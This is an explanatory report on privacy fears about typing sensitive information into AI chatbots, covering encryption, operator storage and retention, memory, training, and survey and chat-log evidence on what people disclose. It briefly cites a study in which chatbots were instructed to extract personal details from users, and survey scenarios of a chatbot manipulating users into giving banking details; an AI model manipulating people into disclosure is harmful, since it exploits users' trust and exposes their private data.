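# Privacy fears about sharing sensitive information with AI chatbots

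## What happens to a message sent to a chatbot?

People ask AI chatbots about symptoms, debts, disputes at work and trouble at home. Many hesitate over how much to type because they do not know who will keep, read or reuse the text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a conversational service that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot and holds its records. Sensitive information is anything whose exposure could harm someone, such as details of health, money, sex, legal trouble or confidential work.

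Whether the hesitation makes sense depends first on where the text goes. A woman who has just received blood test results might copy the whole page, including her name and date of birth, into a consumer chatbot and ask what the raised liver values mean. Her name is an identifier, a detail that points directly to a person, and her date of birth makes it hard to confuse her with anyone who shares the name.

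### On the way to the operator

Her browser encrypts the message before it leaves the phone, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. The browser and server agree on a cipher, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and they establish a secret key that nobody monitoring the connection can work out. The owner of the café Wi-Fi, the internet provider or a government tapping the cable can see that she is connected to the chatbot's servers, but cannot read the blood values.

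Eavesdroppers can still see the size and timing of the encrypted data. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces them, and encryption leaves the length of each piece almost unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested what an eavesdropper could learn from this. They put 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers only on packet sizes and timings. They projected that, if one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, the classifiers could pick out 5 to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. The test covered a single topic, and some operators have since added countermeasures, though none of the three defences they tested closed the leak completely. In the blood-test case, an eavesdropper who had prepared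 for the topic might learn that someone on this connection was asking about liver disease, but couldn't see the name or the numbers.

### Why the operator can read it

TLS encrypts a message while it travels to the chatbot's operator. The operator's servers have a copy of the key and decrypt the message when it arrives.

This differs from the end-to-end encryption of some messaging apps, where only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys and the company forwards text it cannot read. A messaging company only has to deliver the text, whereas a chatbot's operator has to compute on it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a description of the company's own server system for AI, says that complete end-to-end encryption is not an option for a large model in a data centre because the model needs the request in unencrypted form. Confidential computing is an attempt to get round this problem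 by processing data inside protected hardware meant to shut out the machine's owner.

Once the message is decrypted, staff with enough access to the servers could in principle read the blood test. This can happen by accident. Apple's engineers describe a machine at the edge of the data centre that decrypts incoming traffic and logs thousands of requests during troubleshooting, and an administrator who copies users' data while backing up a live server in an outage. A criminal who steals an administrator's credentials could read the same data. Apple was arguing for its own product, but these are ordinary hazards of cloud servers, and the woman would not see any of them happen.

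To produce that answer, the operator's software combines the operator's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, perhaps some stored notes about the user, and the new message into one text for the model. The model then generates the reply a word or part of a word at a time. The reply is sensitive too, because it may state outright what a reader would otherwise have to infer from the numbers, for instance that such values can be a sign of heavy drinking.

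A chatbot's operator does not need to keep a message after answering it, but the text can remain in memory anyway. For *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers put random codes in prompts and searched the serving software's memory after the replies had been sent. They found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt, and copies of earlier users' prompts remained while the software handled later requests. The experiment covered one serving system, and exploiting these copies would require access to the machine's memory. An operator that wants prompts to disappear after the reply evidently has to design the system to remove them.

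### The stored record

Operators of consumer chatbots normally save conversations on purpose. The conversation log is the operator's stored record of a user's messages, uploaded files and the chatbot's replies. Retention is how long the operator keeps it. Operators also collect data about the context of the exchange. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists device identifiers, general location and the intermediate steps the model took among the data it collects. Users can see the chat in their history. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who confide in chatbots about their mental health, describes how companies have more detailed and longer-lasting access to these histories than users do, and how the platform decides what users can see.

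Automated safety checks also scan conversations for fraud, abuse and other breaches of the rules. A question about liver values should not trigger them. If a classifier does flag a chat, the provider may keep the text longer or use it to train safety systems, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The classifier's score is another record about the conversation, which the chat history does not ordinarily show.

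People read some conversations. OpenAI's stated reasons are investigating abuse or a security incident, answering a support request, handling legal matters and improving the models, and the readers may be outside contractors as well as staff. Operators often cut the link between a chat and its account before reviewers see it. In the blood test example, this removes her account details, but her name and date of birth remain in the text she pasted unless another filter catches them. She would not ordinarily find out that anyone had read it.

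Secondary use means any use of a conversation other than answering the user, such as reviewing it to improve the product or using it for advertising. The secondary use people hear about most is training, in which the operator uses conversations to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Whether the blood test can be used for training depends on the type of account and often on an opt-out, a setting that stops a use that otherwise happens by default. Operators may try to remove personal details first. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in the training data, which doesn't guarantee that all of it is removed. People who prepare the data may see the text. The user can check her setting but can't see whether her conversation was used.

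When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen immediately, but the operator removes it from storage later. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes this two-stage process. Backups are one reason for a delay, since operators make them to preserve data if the main system fails. Some copies can survive longer, with no sign of them on the user's screen: text that a classifier flagged, text that the operator must keep for legal reasons, or a copy that the operator unlinked from the account before a reviewer received it.

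### Chat history, saved memory and the trained model

People talk about what a chatbot "remembers", and the word runs together things that sit in different places.

The chat history lets the user view the conversation log as a list of past conversations she can reopen. Saved memory is a set of notes about the user that the service keeps apart from any single chat and uses in later ones. After the blood test, such a note might read "has raised liver values, wants to cut down on alcohol". When she asks for a dinner recipe a month later, the software can add the note to the text the model receives, without changing the model itself, and she gets a recipe without wine in the sauce. Deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete the note, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the summary of remembered details that a user can inspect may be incomplete.

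A chatbot's trained model is a set of parameters that serves every user, and pasting a blood test into a chat does not change it. If the operator later includes the conversation in a training run, the parameters shift very slightly, but they contain no entry under the user's name that anyone could look up or erase. Models do sometimes store passages from their training data and reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. For a chatbot to reveal the user's liver values to a stranger this way, the conversation would have to go into training with the values intact, the model would have to memorise that passage, and the stranger's question would have to prompt the model to reproduce it. A leaked conversation log would expose the user far more directly.

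### Whose account it is

All this applies to consumer accounts, which individuals open for personal use on the operator's standard terms. With a business account, an employer, school or public body signs the contract, and its staff or students use the chatbot under those terms. Operators commonly leave business conversations out of training unless the customer agrees otherwise, but they may still store the conversations. Anthropic, for example, keeps saved chats in its business products too, so that people can return to them. The organisation also has some control over the settings, and an employee who pastes in a blood test at work has to think about the employer as well as the operator.

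A developer account lets another company's software send text directly to a chatbot operator's model, and the person using that software may never notice. If someone uploads test results to a diet app that uses a model this way, the text reaches both the app maker and the operator, and each may keep its own record under its own terms. An operator's promise not to train on developers' data does not bind the app maker. Two people can therefore paste the same page into what looks like the same chatbot and have quite different records kept of it.

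### What the user cannot tell from the screen

Even someone who understood every step above would be unsure how long the operator will store the text and what else it will use the text for. Retention can vary with a setting, a safety flag, a legal claim or a click on the feedback button, so the operator may keep conversations from one account for different lengths of time. Companies also tend to describe their purposes in broad phrases such as improving or developing services. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that they often lacked essential information about the companies' practices.

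A clearer policy could settle how an operator promises to store and use messages, but it could not show whether the servers behave as described. Apple notes that outside researchers generally cannot verify an operator's claim that it does not log certain data, and that a routine software update could start logging that data without anyone outside noticing. Even an honest company can be wrong about its own systems for this reason. Even a clear policy on storage and use is therefore harder to rely on when outsiders cannot check it.

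### Why a conversation reveals more than a form

A laboratory's web form would have asked for a name, a date of birth and perhaps a reason for the test. In the chat, the woman may volunteer that her father died of cirrhosis, that she has not told her husband, and that she is about to apply for life insurance, because a more detailed question gets a better answer. King and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that users can tell a chatbot whatever they like, that the back-and-forth encourages them to go deeper, and that they can attach documents, images and recordings. Some of what she types is about her father and her husband, who never used the service.

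Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, compared forms with chatbot conversations. They offered 50 people an optional form with an open question and fields such as age, income and religion, in return for a more personal chat. Two other groups, of 40 and 43 people, talked to chatbots instead and disclosed far more. This comparison overstates the effect of conversation, though, because the researchers had instructed those chatbots to extract personal details. In ordinary use, disclosure varies with what people want from the chatbot. In the ChatGPT histories studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed personal information in more than 35% of their turns when they treated it as a companion, compared with 18 to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

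A reader of the log can also infer things the user never stated. In a hypothetical case Jennifer King gives in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), someone asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, and the system classifies them as medically vulnerable.

Chats differ less from search queries than from forms in how much they reveal. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of the same 212 people in India. They removed chat messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then had a language model guess personal traits from each history. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Guesses from chats were better than those from Google searches for age (0.54 against 0.44), education (0.78 against 0.73) and voting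 preference (0.52 against 0.46). Google searches did better than chats for income (0.62 against 0.56) and slightly better for gender, and YouTube searches did best for religion. On this evidence, chats expose some traits more than searches do, but not all of them.

The model's wrong guesses also followed a pattern. In the wider sample of 1,057 people from four countries, it mistook half of the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed nobody over 45 in the right age group. A user who leaves her name out of the text she pastes may therefore still be profiled, and parts of the profile may be false.

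## How worried are people, and what do they hold back?

People have to decide how much sensitive information, such as a blood test result, to share with a chatbot without being able to see who will read it. Surveys are the main evidence on how they decide. The share of respondents who feel uneasy ranges from about a quarter to nine in ten across surveys, and much of that variation comes from whom the researchers asked and how they phrased the question.

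### Health information in national surveys

The strongest evidence concerns health in the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 people that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026. Respondents came from Pew's standing panel, which is designed to represent all US adults. About a third (34%) used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as working out the cause of a symptom or making sense of lab results. Pew asked only this group how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Of these users, 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% said somewhat, and 26% said not too or not at all.

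Among people who already ask chatbots health questions, about as many are comfortable as uncomfortable, and the most common answer is lukewarm. These results exclude the two thirds of adults who don't use chatbots this way, who are probably warier. Only 21% of adults who felt more concerned than excited about the spread of AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who felt more excited. Discomfort among all adults is therefore likely to be higher than 26%.

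KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, most of them from a panel that recruits at random by post and telephone. Of all respondents, 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of personal medical information that people give to AI tools. The survey's margin of error was 3 percentage points.

The Pew and KFF results are closer than they look. The surveys cover different groups and treat the middle answer in opposite ways. Someone with mixed feelings can truthfully tell Pew that she is somewhat comfortable and tell KFF that she is somewhat concerned. KFF's 77% includes people who were "somewhat" concerned, but Pew didn't count people who were "somewhat" comfortable as comfortable. If it had, its figure would have been 71% of health users.

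KFF also found that, of the 32% of adults who had used AI for health advice in the past year, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, which comes to 13% of all adults. Most of those who had done so (65%) were concerned about the information's privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned.

The best national figure on personal information in general comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. It found that 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure. The question covered AI of every kind, so some respondents may have been thinking of hackers or scam calls rather than anything they might type into a chatbot.

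### What users say they would withhold

Academic researchers have asked much more detailed questions, but of smaller groups of volunteers. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. They recruited through Prolific, a website whose members answer research surveys for pay, and left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Seven in ten participants had a university degree.

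Malki and colleagues showed participants a made-up chatbot called ConvoGenie and asked how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of information with it when that information was relevant to the conversation. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "not at all willing" to "very willing". The table leaves out the middle point, "moderately willing".

| Kind of information | Not at all willing | Slightly willing | Quite or very willing |
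|---|---|---|---|
| Banking details | 93.4% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Photos of themselves or people they know | 69.7% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Name, phone number or email address | 65.9% | 22.3% | 4.2% |
| Credit score | 50.7% | 20.9% | 9.9% |
| Work documents, reports or code | 47.9% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Personal life and relationships | 32.7% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Monthly budget and purchases | 28.4% | 28.4% | 21.4% |
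| Health, fitness or medical history | 20.9% | 31.7% | 27.5% |
| Religion or political affiliation | 16.6% | 20.4% | 40.7% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 17.1% | 46.4% |
| Age, race or gender | 9.5% | 16.6% | 42.2% |
| Personality and interests | 5.7% | 8.5% | 58.3% |

People are most reluctant to share information that a thief or impostor could use. Two thirds would refuse outright to give a name or contact details, while only one in seven would refuse to state their sexual orientation, which could do far more damage in the wrong hands than an email address. One possible reason is that participants thought a secret was harmless without a name attached. If so, they overlooked that an operator can store a conversation under the name on a user's account, even if she never types it in the chat. Malki and colleagues point out that most chatbots require an email address at sign-up, and that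 few participants had used an anonymous one.

Health ranks in the middle of the table. About a fifth of respondents would share nothing about their health, and just over half would share little or nothing if we include the "slightly willing", even when the conversation called for it. Women were less willing than men to share several kinds of information, including photos, budgets and sexual orientation. Malki and colleagues ran about thirty statistical models to look for such differences, so some of the smaller effects they report may be due to chance.

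A second survey suggests that answers change a lot when the question leaves out the phrase "where that information is relevant". Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice* (2026). They posted the link on LinkedIn, X and Reddit and asked friends and colleagues to pass it on, which made the respondents much younger than the US population. Participants ticked the kinds of information they were most hesitant to share with a chatbot, without being given a task that required any of it. Most ticked credit card numbers (94.8%), social security numbers (91.4%), phone numbers (82.8%) and medical information (70.0%). Religion and sexual orientation were again much lower, at 18.7% each.

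The order is broadly the same as in Britain, but the medical figure is more than three times the share of British users who refused outright to share health information. The different country and sample may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. Few people would volunteer a medical history to a chatbot for no reason, and hesitating is a much weaker response than refusing. When Malki and colleagues tested their own questionnaire without asking people to assume the information was relevant, many found the question hard to answer because they couldn't imagine why they would share it.

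Gumusel and colleagues also asked more generally how comfortable people were sharing personal information with chatbots. About 61% were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable, and about 20% were comfortable or very comfortable. These users were much less comfortable than Pew's health users, but people asked about "personal information" could as easily think of card numbers as of minor health problems.

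### Which uses of a conversation worry people most

Malki and colleagues then described ten things that might happen to a conversation. For each one, they asked participants whether they had thought of it before, whether they thought it was possible, and how concerned they were about it, on a five-point scale.

| Scenario | Had thought of it | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
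| A cyberattack leaks chats, names and email addresses | 51.7% | 93.8% | 63.0% |
| Predictions from budgeting chats go to credit agencies and affect a credit score | 19.9% | 79.6% | 59.2% |
| The chatbot manipulates a user into giving banking details | 21.3% | 64.0% | 51.7% |
| Advertisers buy insights from health chats and target the user | 39.3% | 91.9% | 51.7% |
| A browser extension secretly captures and leaks prompts | 25.1% | 89.1% | 45.0% |
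| A skilled user makes the chatbot output other people's data | 26.5% | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Information stays in the model after deletion of the original | 51.7% | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| The authorities use a chat history as evidence | 46.4% | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| The company's staff read a chat history | 39.8% | 91.0% | 25.2% |
| The company trains its models on chat histories | 75.8% | 99.1% | 9.0% |

Training worried people least, and it is the secondary use they have most often heard of. Nearly three quarters were only a little concerned about it or not at all. A third were very concerned about manipulation by the chatbot, a larger share than for any other scenario, while 17.5% were not concerned at all, perhaps because many thought it couldn't happen.

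Participants were less bothered by staff or police reading their chats than by companies profiting from them. Malki and colleagues suggest that people distinguish between a reputable party looking at their data and commercial reuse they can't predict or control.

The wording also pushed the answers in this direction. The credit scenario ends with damage to someone's credit score, and the cyberattack puts names and chats on the open internet. The training scenario describes no harm, only the company using chats to "train and improve" its models, which sounds like a benefit. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants took training to mean general product improvement and didn't connect it with memorisation. Participants were much more concerned about a stranger extracting other people's data, which fits that reading because training on conversations is one way such data gets into a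 model. The 9% is better evidence of how people react to the word "training" than of whether they would accept its possible consequences.

### What users do about it

Few of the British participants had taken many steps to protect themselves. On average, they had taken 1.4 of the eight steps listed. The most common was deleting the chat history (31.3%), which many expected to achieve more than it does. Some had removed personal information from a prompt (27.0%) or read about chatbots' handling of data in a blog, forum or similar source (26.1%), and 23.7% said they had read the privacy policy. Only 15 people (7.1%) had opted out of training.

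That last figure doesn't prove that people are indifferent to privacy, because only 28.9% knew the opt-out existed, and training was the use that bothered them least. Opting out of training does little for someone who fears a data breach, since the operator may still store the conversation.

The list also left out the simple precaution of keeping sensitive matters away from chatbots. When asked in an open-ended question what would help protect their privacy, 67 participants named steps individuals can take, mostly limiting what they typed. Some replaced names and email addresses with placeholders, some made their questions vaguer, and others never used chatbots for anything sensitive. People in that last group could score zero out of eight, while someone who had exported a copy of their chats would score one, even though exporting does not protect privacy.

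Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*, asked what people actually share, and compared chatbot users with non-users. They recruited 422 English speakers on Prolific, about a third in the UK and nearly a quarter each in South Africa and the rest of Europe. They chose groups of similar size, so the group sizes don't show how common each group is. Of the participants, 138 used only online services such as ChatGPT. Another 163 ran a model on their own computer, where the text need not reach an operator, and 122 of these also used online services. The remaining 121 didn't use chatbots.

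Among those who used only online services, 54.3% had never shared anything about their mental health with a chatbot, and 92% had never shared account credentials. Zufferey and colleagues warn against counting all of this as holding back. In the same group, 62.3% had never mentioned their religion, yet most weren't worried at all about a chatbot knowing it. They had presumably never had a reason to bring it up.

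People who used both online chatbots and a local model, which runs on their own computer, shared more with the online services than other users did. Only 19.7% of them had never shared anything about their mental health with an online chatbot. They also used online services more often and for more purposes, including emotional support. Half gave privacy as a reason for running a local model, but more (59%) mentioned availability, for instance when the internet connection fails. However, some people counted as local-model users may have thought the question meant an app on their phone. In Zufferey and colleagues' first screening survey, 36% of people who used online services said they also ran a local model, which is surprisingly high given the technical effort involved.

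Non-users were the most worried group. About three quarters were at least moderately worried about a chatbot service having access to data on their physical health, compared with roughly half of users. The gap was smaller for location and wealth, because most users worried about those too. Cross-sectional data like these can't show whether worry keeps people from using chatbots or using chatbots makes people less worried.

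### People who stay away altogether

Surveys of chatbot users leave out people who refuse to use chatbots and so share nothing with them. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 51% of US adults didn't use chatbots. Pew asked them whether each of several possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by concern about data privacy (54%, according to Search Engine Journal) and inaccurate information (45%). Only 3% cited fear that other people would judge them.

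Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than a quarter of American adults avoid chatbots at least partly because of privacy concerns. Zufferey and colleagues got a very different result when they asked the non-users in their study to explain in their own words why they stayed away, rather than choose reasons from a list. Of the 103 who gave a usable answer, 65% said they had no need or opportunity to use a chatbot. Only about 10% mentioned a lack of trust, and some of those doubted the chatbots' answers rather than the handling of their data.

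A list reminds people of reasons they hold but wouldn't have thought to mention, and it makes agreeing easy. People answering an open question give whatever reason comes to mind first. Pew's sample is far better, so privacy is probably a real consideration for about half of American non-users. For most of them it may not be the deciding one, since a person with no use for a chatbot has little reason to weigh its risks.

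### Sharing and withholding at work

Employees who use chatbots can expose information that belongs to an employer or a client, and may lose their jobs over it. Pew found in February that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for work tasks.

The most quoted figure on what people type into AI tools comes from a 2025–2026 survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit that promotes online safety, and the software company CybSafe. In the survey, 43% admitted sharing sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. The material included internal documents (50%), client data (44%) and financial data (42%). The survey also found that 58% of AI users had received no training on the risks. CybSafe has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells software for improving staff security habits.

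The survey covered 6,500 people in seven countries, but its 43 percent figure is vaguer than it looks. *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, a report from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, presents it as a share of all workers, whereas the Alliance's summary lists it among results for people who use AI. "Internal documents" can mean anything from the minutes of a routine meeting to a merger plan. An employee who shared information without the employer's knowledge might also have broken no rule, for example by using the company's own business account.

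In the British survey, by contrast, nearly half of Malki and colleagues' participants (47.9%) were not at all willing to share work documents, reports or code, even when relevant. They were less willing to share work content than information about their health or relationships. People who used chatbots for work were also more likely than others to remove personal information from prompts and to opt out of training. Both surveys may well be right, because many workers refuse to paste in company material while many others do it quietly, and a single employee who does so can cause a leak. Zufferey and colleagues cite Samsung, where employees exposed confidential source code by using a chatbot for work.

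### Surveys by companies that sell privacy and security

Some of the most alarming survey figures in the press come from companies that sell more when people worry about privacy. The figures may still be accurate, but this is a reason to look closely at how each company found its respondents.

Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* (2026) has the weakest basis for its headline. Malwarebytes sells security software, and it surveyed 1,235 readers of its own newsletter in January and February 2026, who it says are "probably skewed towards the privacy conscious". The 90% were worried about AI using their data without consent, which few people would probably say they were happy about. The newsletter's readers also don't represent the general public well, since 43% of them had stopped using ChatGPT, while the share of American adults who use it rose from 34% to 44% over the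 past year in Pew's surveys.

Malwarebytes reports that 84% of its readers had not shared personal health information with AI tools. KFF found that a similar share of American adults, 87%, had not entered medical information into one, though its question was somewhat narrower. The comparison suggests that even when most people have never shared something, they aren't necessarily wary of sharing it.

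DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* reports a June 2026 survey with a better sample, 1,944 US adults from a commercial online panel, with quotas to match the country on age, gender and region. DuckDuckGo runs a search engine and a chatbot service, and promotes both as private. Among respondents who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among all respondents, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, and 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data.

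The 58% is not directly comparable with the 9% of British users who were quite or very concerned about training. Discomfort is a milder feeling than serious concern, and a quarter of the British users were at least moderately concerned. DuckDuckGo also included people who don't use AI, and it presents the 58% as how people feel once they know about the practice. Its questionnaire covered a list of unwelcome facts, such as that courts can demand chats and that employees can review them. People who have just read that list are likely to view training less favorably than people who have just read about a company improving its models. Most people probably have no firm opinion about training and respond to how someone describes it.

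For *AI chatbots* (2026), the Finnish security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in April, half in the US and half in the UK. It doesn't say how it recruited them, so the percentages are weak national estimates, but comparisons within the survey are more useful. Only 16.7% of users said they had entered sensitive information, yet 33.9% used chatbots for personal advice on health, money or relationships. Many of those seeking advice apparently didn't consider what they had typed sensitive.

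F-Secure also asked 280 non-users why they stayed away. Of these, 42.9% chose distrust and 42.5% chose having no need, but only 11.8% chose the specific worry about stored conversations. About half (51.4%) said they wouldn't use a chatbot even if it came with a strong security guarantee. This is one of the more believable results in the company surveys, because F-Secure would presumably like to sell such guarantees and the result doesn't help it do so.

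### Why the answers vary so much

The level of detail in a question can change the result, even within one questionnaire. When Zufferey and colleagues asked how worried people would be about a chatbot service knowing their political views, 65.3% of those who used only online services were slightly worried or not worried at all. When asked about sharing a list of votes and political support, only 19.6% of the same group were very or extremely comfortable. The two questions use different scales, so the drop is only a rough measure. But people can more easily picture a stranger reading a list of their votes than knowing their "political views", so answers to general questions may well understate how worried they would be about a particular leak.

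The order of questions matters too. Zufferey and colleagues asked non-users why they didn't use chatbots near the start, before any questions about data. Near the end, after going through 20 kinds of personal data one at a time, they asked users what would make them stop, and 53% of the 258 who answered gave a privacy reason. They acknowledge that the earlier questions may have influenced those answers. This doesn't mean that half of all users are about to quit, particularly as some said they would do so if chatbots stored their personal data, which the services they were using commonly do.

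How a survey recruits people can bias its results in either direction. Pew and KFF start from a sample meant to represent the whole country, whereas Prolific and commercial panels start from people who signed up to answer questions online. Someone who hates giving personal details to websites is unlikely to join, so these panels may well miss the most private people, while a survey of a security newsletter's readers includes too many of them. Quotas for age and gender don't correct for this. DuckDuckGo gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, but that covers only random sampling error, not the effect of who volunteers.

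All of these surveys also rely on self-reports. Nearly a quarter of Malki and colleagues' participants claimed to have read a chatbot's privacy policy, while a British study they cite found that fewer than 1% of visitors clicked on one. Reports of holding back may also be inaccurate, because people forget what they typed months ago and may not count a remark about a father's drinking as personal information. The ChatGPT histories studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT* contained personal details even when participants only wanted advice or practical help. Comparing what people say they withhold with their own chat histories would show how accurate these reports are. Both Malki and colleagues and Zufferey and colleagues recommend studying real conversations next.

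## Why do people share secrets they say they want to protect?

Most of the Americans who had uploaded medical information to an AI tool told KFF they were concerned about its privacy. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this gap between the concern people state about privacy and what they do to protect it. Telling another party personal things about oneself, as these users did, is called self-disclosure.

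Some scholars doubt that there is a paradox. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites Daniel Solove's warning that calling it a paradox oversimplifies behaviour that depends heavily on context and may hide people's specific reasons. A person may upload a blood test despite worrying about privacy, just as someone can dread an operation and still have it. The worry contradicts the behaviour only if it outweighed what the person gained, and surveys rarely measure that.

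### What people type in practice

Logs of real conversations don't depend on people remembering what they shared. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The study used commercial software to search for identifiers and GPT-4 to label sensitive topics. The software flagged something in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive matter that such software misses, such as drug use or sexual preferences, and 4.1% concerned healthcare.

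The 70% figure greatly overstates self-disclosure because the software counted the names of organisations and fictional characters, and mistook some programming code for web addresses. A more useful finding is that identifying details turned up in tasks that don't feel personal, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation is thinking about the language, and may never consider whether she wants to share its contents.

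Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read 200 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through the browser extension ShareGPT. One user, apparently a lawyer, pasted in client information to get help with an opening statement. Another supplied a transaction history from a cryptocurrency platform, and a third shared an email exchange about poor living conditions, including a staff member's name and phone number. The researchers confirmed identifying details in 106 of the 200 conversations, but they had deliberately picked more of the chats in which software had already found some, so this isn't an estimate of how common such details are.

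Neither collection represents ordinary use. WildChat required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect it attracted people who wanted to hide activities such as writing erotic stories or trying to get round a model's rules. ShareGPT holds only conversations that somebody chose to share. Conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.2 hours in WildChat. A few very long chats raise the 16.6-hour average, but public collections probably miss much of what happens when people return to the same conversation for days.

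The chat histories that Zaman and Garimella collected in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan are better evidence because they cover everything in a person's exported account. A language model flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages. Of the flagged messages, a quarter concerned work and education, 18.7% habits and lifestyle, 11.6% mood or personality, and 3.9% physical health, which is about 1.3% of all messages. Roughly 8,000 messages contained account credentials, which are among the things people most often say they would never share. People who will sell researchers their whole chat history are presumably less guarded than most, so these rates may be too high for the general public.

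### Weighing the benefit against the harm

The best-known explanation of such sharing is the privacy calculus, which *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, describes as a "deliberate cost-benefit calculation". On this theory, a person shares when the expected benefit exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by its cost:

benefit > probability of harm × cost of harm

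Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an explanation of her results is worth $20 to the woman with the blood test, and that she would lose $5,000 in higher premiums if a life insurer learned of them. She breaks even when the probability of harm is 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4%. If the true probability is 0.1%, her expected loss is $5 and she should share the results, but if it is 1%, her expected loss is $50 and she should keep them to herself.

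She cannot tell these cases apart. The probability of harm depends on who can open the conversation log and what insurers can buy, and she cannot see either, but the benefit arrives within seconds. A sensible person could reason correctly and still misjudge the risk by a factor of ten.

People do seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 19 chatbot users in the summer of 2023, and all 19 considered whether the chatbot seemed able to help. Eight accepted the privacy risk to get something done, including the man who called it "a fair game". Five had avoided some tasks altogether. One wanted financial advice but couldn't bring himself to state his family's income, and he gave up after getting generic answers. Fifteen had compromised, for instance by leaving out names, inventing details or asking only general questions.

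The theory is hard to test because it can fit almost any behaviour. Whether or not someone shares a secret, we can say that she weighed the benefit against the harm and chose accordingly. Interviews can't settle the matter, because people asked to justify an old conversation may describe a trade-off they never considered at the time. The most sensitive chats are also probably missing, since participants chose which conversations to show and could black out parts of them, and one eligible person withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data.

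The calculation also changes if people care less about later losses. Kwesi and colleagues point to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate rewards far more weight than later consequences. If the woman in the example expects any trouble with insurers to be years away and gives it a fifth of its full weight, she will treat the $5,000 loss as $1,000 and accept a risk of up to 2% instead of 0.4%.

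A user may also fail to consider how sharing affects other people. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had uploaded research data containing people's full names and personal experiences. She considered this acceptable because her purpose wasn't commercial, but she was uncomfortable with someone else sharing her own data.

### When the alternative is no help

Some people get a far larger benefit than a convenient explanation of a lab report. In August and September 2024, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least monthly. Ten described professional care as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One, a student with a part-time job, had wanted a counsellor but couldn't pay for one. Another, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends at the time, few therapists nearby and bad past experiences with care.

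Thirteen interviewees worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders obtaining their chats, and five worried about hackers. Yet none of the interviewees wanted to stop, and seven said immediate relief mattered more than a distant harm. The privacy calculus explains this fairly well. If a chat replaces a therapy session worth $150 to someone who can't afford one, the break-even probability in the invented example rises from 0.4% to 3%.

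In KFF's national survey, 19% of people who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% compared with 14%).

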